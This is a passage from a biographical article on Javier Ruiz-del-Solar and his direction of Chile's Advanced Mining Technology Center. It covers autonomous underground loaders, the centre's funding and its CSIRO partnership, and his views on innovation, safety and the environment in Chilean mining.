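| 2017 | | Start of a project under Fondef, a state fund for applied research |
| 2017–2018 | 8 | Industrial tests |

The timeline also lists level 9, in 2018 or 2019. Ruiz-del-Solar assigned the ratings himself, and they cover two technologies, one more advanced than the other.

GHH's presentation supports the dates for the navigation work. In October 2017 Riedel reported that an underground test had begun at the San Gerónimo mine, in a public-private project backed by GIZ, the German development agency. The project's aim, accessible automation for safer and more efficient underground mining in Chile, nearly matches the title of a project in Ruiz-del-Solar's ANID profile. The trade journal Mining Report described a self-driving GHH loader for medium-sized mines and credited the AMTC with a way to navigate without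 GPS.

The high ratings, levels 8 and 9, fit navigation better than autonomous loading, if they fit either. Riedel set out a separate path for loading, from a study of the process to a scale model, a real LHD and finally technology transfer. Tampier's 2021 paper still validated the system in parts, and the test in Germany was the first of the whole sequence in a working mine.

The group planned to protect and sell the technology. By July 2019 it had one software registration and three patent applications, and it later patented the digging method and the way of detecting a collision from skidding and transmission pressure. Ruiz del Solar said that one equipment manufacturer and one mining supplier, which he did not name, were "in process" of licensing the technology. GHH is an obvious candidate for the manufacturer, since it supplied both test machines.

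A research centre needs such a partner. Mascaró, Parra-Tsunekawa and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Development and testing of autonomous mining equipment in underground mines* that manufacturers normally automate their own machines, and they offered the AMTC's work as an example for outside developers. Ruiz-del-Solar named two obstacles for outsiders: mining vehicles have no common standard for connecting new software, and contracts often forbid anyone but the manufacturer to modify the vehicles. He had also worked on the first obstacle, and his ANID profile lists studies for an interoperability standard.

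The latest work described in his 2025 paper began in November 2024, when the group started tuning the system to meet the customer's production targets at the German mine. The paper reports a "good chance" that the mine will adopt the system but mentions no completed licence or sale. So by April 2025 the loading system had worked in two real mines but was not yet in regular production.

Large manufacturers have meanwhile sold more automated machines. Codelco ordered another Sandvik loader and automation system for El Teniente, for delivery in 2024, according to *Sandvik grows AutoMine partnership with Codelco at El Teniente*. The AMTC instead studied requirements for semi-autonomous loaders and trucks in the mine's new level and provided engineering support for their industrial validation, according to the ANID profile.

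Ruiz-del-Solar wrote in 2025 that no commercial system could load by itself in block caving or sublevel stoping mines. His claim did not cover sublevel caving, the method used at the Kiruna iron mine in Sweden. International Mining reported that Kiruna was expanding its fleet with autonomous loading technology from Sandvik and Epiroc. The AMTC's system gained a competitor in Germany in July 2026, when the manufacturer Aramine and the software company sensmore announced an automated loader for underground production at a Cemex site, according to Global Mining Review's *Aramine and sensmore bring the Aramac L140B underground loader*.

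## Directing the AMTC, and his public positions on technology in Chile

The autonomous loader was one of many projects at the AMTC. Between 2009 and 2019 the centre carried out 206 projects with mining companies, their suppliers and other partners, according to slides from a talk Ruiz del Solar gave in July 2019. He had directed the centre from the start, and he made most of his public statements about technology in that role.

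### From an idea to a research centre

Ruiz-del-Solar and Enrique Rubio, a young mining engineer in the same faculty, had the idea for the AMTC by 2005. Rubio explained the reasoning in the faculty's magazine, Revista FCFM (2009). During his doctorate he had visited mining research centres around the world, and found that each either did not develop technology or lacked students, academics or mines like Chile's. He thought the Universidad de Chile had everything it needed. Chile supplied 35% of the world's copper market at the time, but had no organisation specialising in technology development for the industry.

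In March 2009 CONICYT chose the proposal as one of five centres in the second round of its basal programme. It granted 5,500 million pesos over five years, about US$10 million at the exchange rate the magazine used. The centre also had to raise about 4,000 million pesos from companies and competitive grants. (The magazine prints this figure as "$4.000.000", evidently in thousands of pesos.)

The centre was first called Centro de Tecnología para la Minería, and Ruiz-del-Solar directed it from the award onwards. His title was executive director by the time the faculty announced a partnership with the Australian research agency CSIRO, and the AMTC still used that title in a 2022 press release. No later dated source confirms it, so it is uncertain whether he still holds the post in December 2026.

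The founding team had 57 members from six existing research groups. Their early plans included an unmanned aircraft for exploration, a system for locating people and vehicles underground, and cameras to find defects in copper cathodes, the plates of refined metal that Chile exports. The camera project was similar to Ruiz-del-Solar's doctoral work in Berlin on inspecting surfaces.

The team began with three areas: automation and robotics, mine planning and technology, and geological resources and sustainability. The centre later had nine research groups, which it merged into five so that they could take on larger projects across disciplines, as Ruiz-del-Solar explained in his preamble to AMTC's *Annual Report 2012/2013* (2013). It has kept these five:

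- Exploration and ore deposit modelling looks for ore and estimates how much there is. Discoveries in Chile have become rarer because few easily detected deposits remain near the surface, and the rest lie at great depth or under later sediment.
- Mine planning and design studies, for example, how broken rock moves in a caving mine and in what order to dig.
- Mineral processing and extractive metallurgy covers the steps from rock to metal. One project was a sensor for the size of the bubbles in flotation, the process that separates copper minerals from waste by floating them in a froth.
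- Mining automation includes the work on loaders.
- Water and environmental sustainability measures snow and glaciers in the Andes, among other things, to forecast how much water will reach the rivers.

Ruiz-del-Solar reported to a five-member board chaired by the dean of the faculty. Two members came from mining companies, one each from Codelco and BHP Billiton. Inside the centre, he chaired a council of senior researchers and a committee of group leaders. He also remained a researcher in the automation group, led by another professor, Manuel Duarte.

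### Who pays for the research

Basal funding was the largest single source in the centre's first years, but it covered well under half of the budget:

| Source, 2009–2013 | Million pesos | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Basal funding from CONICYT | 4,100 | 39.6% |
| Industry | 2,636 | 25.5% |
| Basic research grants | 1,686 | 16.3% |
| Precompetitive research and development | 1,460 | 14.1% |
| Universidad de Chile | 380 | 3.7% |
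| International cooperation | 87 | 0.8% |
| Total | 10,349 | 100% |

Precompetitive research is applied work whose results are not yet ready for a company to sell. CONICYT and the university also each provided 400 million pesos for infrastructure, and by 2013 the centre had a four-storey building with ten laboratories.

Judging by its budget, the centre easily met its fundraising target. Industry, research grants and international cooperation came to about 5,870 million pesos, above the 4,000 million it needed. Much of this was also public money, since the state paid for the basic research grants. Basal funding and basic research together made up 56% of the budget.

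Industry paid for many projects, though most were fairly small. Ruiz-del-Solar (2014), in *Advanced Mining Technology Center*, counted 98 projects from 2009 to 2014, 53 of them funded by industry. Dividing the 2009–2013 budget by these counts gives roughly 50 million pesos per industry project and 70 million per project with a grant or international funds. Some industry projects were studies rather than attempts to build something. For example, Codelco paid for his analysis of semi-autonomous loaders in 2013.

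By 2018 the centre's research budget was US$8 million. Industry, competitive grants and basal funding each provided between 25% and 39% of it, or roughly US$2 million to US$3 million. Basal funding's share was therefore no larger than in the early years, and industry's was at least about as large. He counted 174 researchers and graduate students at the centre in both his 2014 and 2019 talks.

*Critical Minerals, Strategic Materials and Mineral Policy*, a World Mining Congress paper, cites the AMTC as an example of a Chilean model that combines academic independence with mixed funding. It argues that long-term public money keeps research centres from depending entirely on companies, and that clear intellectual property rules prevent conflicts. Without such rules, it says, short-term interests can take over knowledge transfer.

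It is harder to show what Chile gets for the money. Universidad de Chile's *RAKIDUAM* describes gains in efficiency and safety, and less harm to health and the environment, at mines that use AMTC technology, but gives no figures. The AMTC's own results for 2012 were 47 journal articles, 39 joint projects with industry, three software registrations and one patent application. These figures measure activity, and a company may pay for a study without changing how it mines.

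Francisco Brieva, the dean and chairman of the board, wrote in the same annual report that the AMTC's experience was proving that universities and industry could work together, but that the economic benefits of these partnerships were "not yet explicit to the parties". He expected the end of the copper boom to make the question more pressing. Ruiz-del-Solar was more optimistic in his preamble, writing that he was convinced, four years after the centre's creation, that it was on the right path.

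### The partnership with CSIRO

The centre's most ambitious partnership, with CSIRO, nearly failed. CSIRO had about 6,500 staff and an annual budget of US$1.2 billion. Sáez writes in *CSIRO-Chile* that CSIRO executives invited the AMTC in 2009 to help set up a research centre in Chile. CSIRO would name three of the new centre's directors and the Universidad de Chile would name two. Large mining companies would contribute money.

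Ruiz-del-Solar predicted in Universidad de Chile's *Un gigante de la innovación* that the joint work would put Chile at the forefront of mining technology worldwide. He also said the new centre would train about a hundred researchers, about forty of whom would work there.

Joint activities began in January 2012, after an application process of more than two and a half years, and lasted six months. In his 2014 slides, Ruiz-del-Solar labelled the next stage, from July 2012 to July 2013, "breakdown and renegotiation". The partners started again under a different model in August 2013, 52 months after the application began.

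He drew up six conditions for a successful relationship of this kind:

1. Both sides must be willing to invest a lot of time, in the negotiations and afterwards.
2. The heads of the institutions must take part in the negotiations.
3. The university needs reasonable experience with contracts, intellectual property and other legal matters.
4. The objectives must be clear.
5. The institution must pay for its researchers' part in the new centre from its own resources, without offering new financial incentives.
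6. It must have the scientific ability.

Only the last is about science. The other five suggest that the trouble lay in negotiation, money or management, but they do not establish which partner was responsible or what caused the break. The episode also complicates the World Mining Congress paper's account of a system whose clear rules prevent conflict, because rules on patents do not settle who runs a joint centre or who pays its staff.

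Ruiz-del-Solar still thought the partnership worthwhile. He said its benefits included better negotiating skills, new equipment, more money for doctoral students and faster progress in technology transfer. The annual report confirms that the centre was working on technology transfer during the renegotiation. It is less clear how much of the progress came from CSIRO, because the centre would have needed to learn about contracts and patents anyway to sell its own inventions.

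### What he thinks Chilean innovation needs

Ruiz-del-Solar called his 2019 talk "Technology for mining made in Chile". The AMTC had used that title for a workshop in April 2013, when he wrote that the motto summed up the centre's mission. His article on robotics research in Chile has a similar emphasis, with a subtitle that ANID lists as beginning "Addressing the needs of the local mining industry".

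Ruiz del Solar concluded in the 2019 talk that mining technology can be developed in Chile, but not by a university alone. He called supplier companies essential for turning prototypes into products and for providing services based on them. The centre's own projects fit this view. It carried out 28 projects with grants from Fondef or from Innova, a programme of the state development agency CORFO, with suppliers as the partners in 17 and mining companies in only 6.

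He also thought medium-sized mines could play an important part in testing new technology. He believed Chile needed a stronger innovation system and more collaboration, and he considered qualified researchers and medium- and long-term research important.

He concluded that entrepreneurship matters but does not suit every problem in mining. He objected to the model in which an innovative start-up tries to solve one of the industry's big problems in two years with 200 million pesos (then less than US$300,000), which he said can work only in some cases.

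The loader project is good evidence for his position, since the loading system was still not in regular production after about ten years of work. A company with two years of money would have spent it all long before the first test in a mine. The project needed access to working mines, a manufacturer willing to lend machines, and people to study the digging process for years.

Other inventions are better suited to small companies. The same talk included a system that surveys tunnels in three dimensions and can cover a kilometre in four hours instead of 250 metres. A firm can sell these surveys without changing a mine's machines or stopping production for long, so it can quickly find out whether mines will pay for them. The time and money a project needs depend largely on how much the new technology interferes with the mine.

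There is also an argument for short deadlines, since a two-year limit forces an earlier test of demand. A project with ten years of funding can continue for a long time without producing anything a mine wants to buy, and researchers have reasons to keep going because they can still publish papers and train students. Brieva's remark about unclear benefits shows that this is a real concern for a centre like the AMTC. One answer would be to fund large problems for longer but require tests in working mines along the way, roughly as happened with the loader.

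In November 2017 the faculty approved Beauchef Minería, a think tank meant to guide and support public policy on mining, according to de la Paz in *Beauchef Minería*. Ruiz-del-Solar's centre, the AMTC, runs it with the faculty's mathematical modelling centre and its mining and industrial engineering departments.

### Environment and safety

Ruiz-del-Solar called the last conclusion of the 2019 talk a "very personal opinion". He said that Chile expects dollars from mining, but also wants the industry to reduce its environmental impact and make its operations safer.

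He had taken the same position in 2009, when the centre opened. He told Revista FCFM then that he wanted Chilean mining to become more efficient and more environmentally responsible, and to offer better working conditions. On safety, he argued that the more technology a mine uses, the further it can keep people from polluted or dangerous places.

One of the centre's projects that followed from these aims was a system for monitoring tailings, the fine waste left after a plant has removed the valuable minerals. Mines store tailings behind dams, which can collapse or leak. The AMTC and its partners developed one index for the physical stability of a tailings deposit and another for its chemical stability, and began to collect the requirements of nearby communities.

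Another project concerned lithium. Producers in the Atacama salt flat pump brine into ponds, where the sun concentrates it. According to the 2019 slides, 70–80% of the water extracted with the brine evaporates. The AMTC proposed using membranes to concentrate the brine without losing the water, and wanted to study how pumping affects the surrounding aquifers and wetlands. In 2019 these were goals for the next research programme.

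A centre that has mining executives on its board and gets much of its money from industry has an obvious conflict of interest when it studies the damage mining does. Public funding reduces the problem. CONICYT, the university and the state water authority funded the centre's early research on glaciers in central Chile, while Codelco's El Teniente division paid for a study of its own water supply and water risks. Both kinds of research are useful, but a company that dislikes the findings can more easily decide not to renew a contract than a public funder can.

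### Remote work, AI and robots for childcare

In 2022 Ruiz-del-Solar took part in a panel on digital technology at "Towards autonomous mining", a seminar organised by Codelco and an association of Chilean technology companies. The AMTC's account, which Mediabanco carried, contains his fullest statement on the future of work in mines. He expected mining over the next twenty years to depend less on new inventions than on existing ones that the industry had not yet widely adopted.

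One example was 5G, which can connect more devices and carry more data. He thought its shorter delay mattered most, because a person steering a machine remotely needs to see the effect of each movement immediately. Fast networks would also let mines use digital twins, which are simulations updated with current data from the real process, and augmented reality for repairs. A worker at the machine without maintenance expertise could follow advice from a remote specialist, such as a person on the surface or an AI.

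He also expected mines to adopt sensors from self-driving cars, such as 3D laser scanners, as they became cheaper and more robust. His group used such sensors in its potash mine tests. Another candidate was the event camera, which transmits only the pixels that have changed. This saves a lot of bandwidth in a tunnel where little moves.

He said that remote operation would spread, that operators would feel almost present at the machine, and that in some processes they would step in only occasionally. His loader divides the work between operator and machine in the same way. This should make mining safer, but it also affects employment, because one operator can look after several machines if each needs a person only now and then. The account of the panel does not cover the effect on employment, and his remarks about AI there concern only its use in mines.

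Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, is linked to Ruiz-del-Solar's career through its sponsors. It lists four sponsoring universities, including the Universidad de Chile and the Universidad Técnica Federico Santa María, where he studied. He has no confirmed role at CENIA, and there is no confirmed joint project between CENIA and the AMTC.

His one known publication devoted to the ethics of robots is older and concerns childcare. In 2010 the British researchers Noel and Amanda Sharkey argued that leaving small children in the care of robots for long periods could damage their emotional development, deceive them about what the machine is, and invade their privacy. Ruiz-del-Solar was one of several researchers who published replies. ANID classes his, *Additional elements on the use of robots for childcare*, as editorial material. The title suggests that he wanted to add considerations to the debate,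 but does not show which side he took. He had some experience of robots with children, since Bender had given talks to schoolchildren, but those were short talks with adults in the room, not the long hours of care that worried the Sharkeys.
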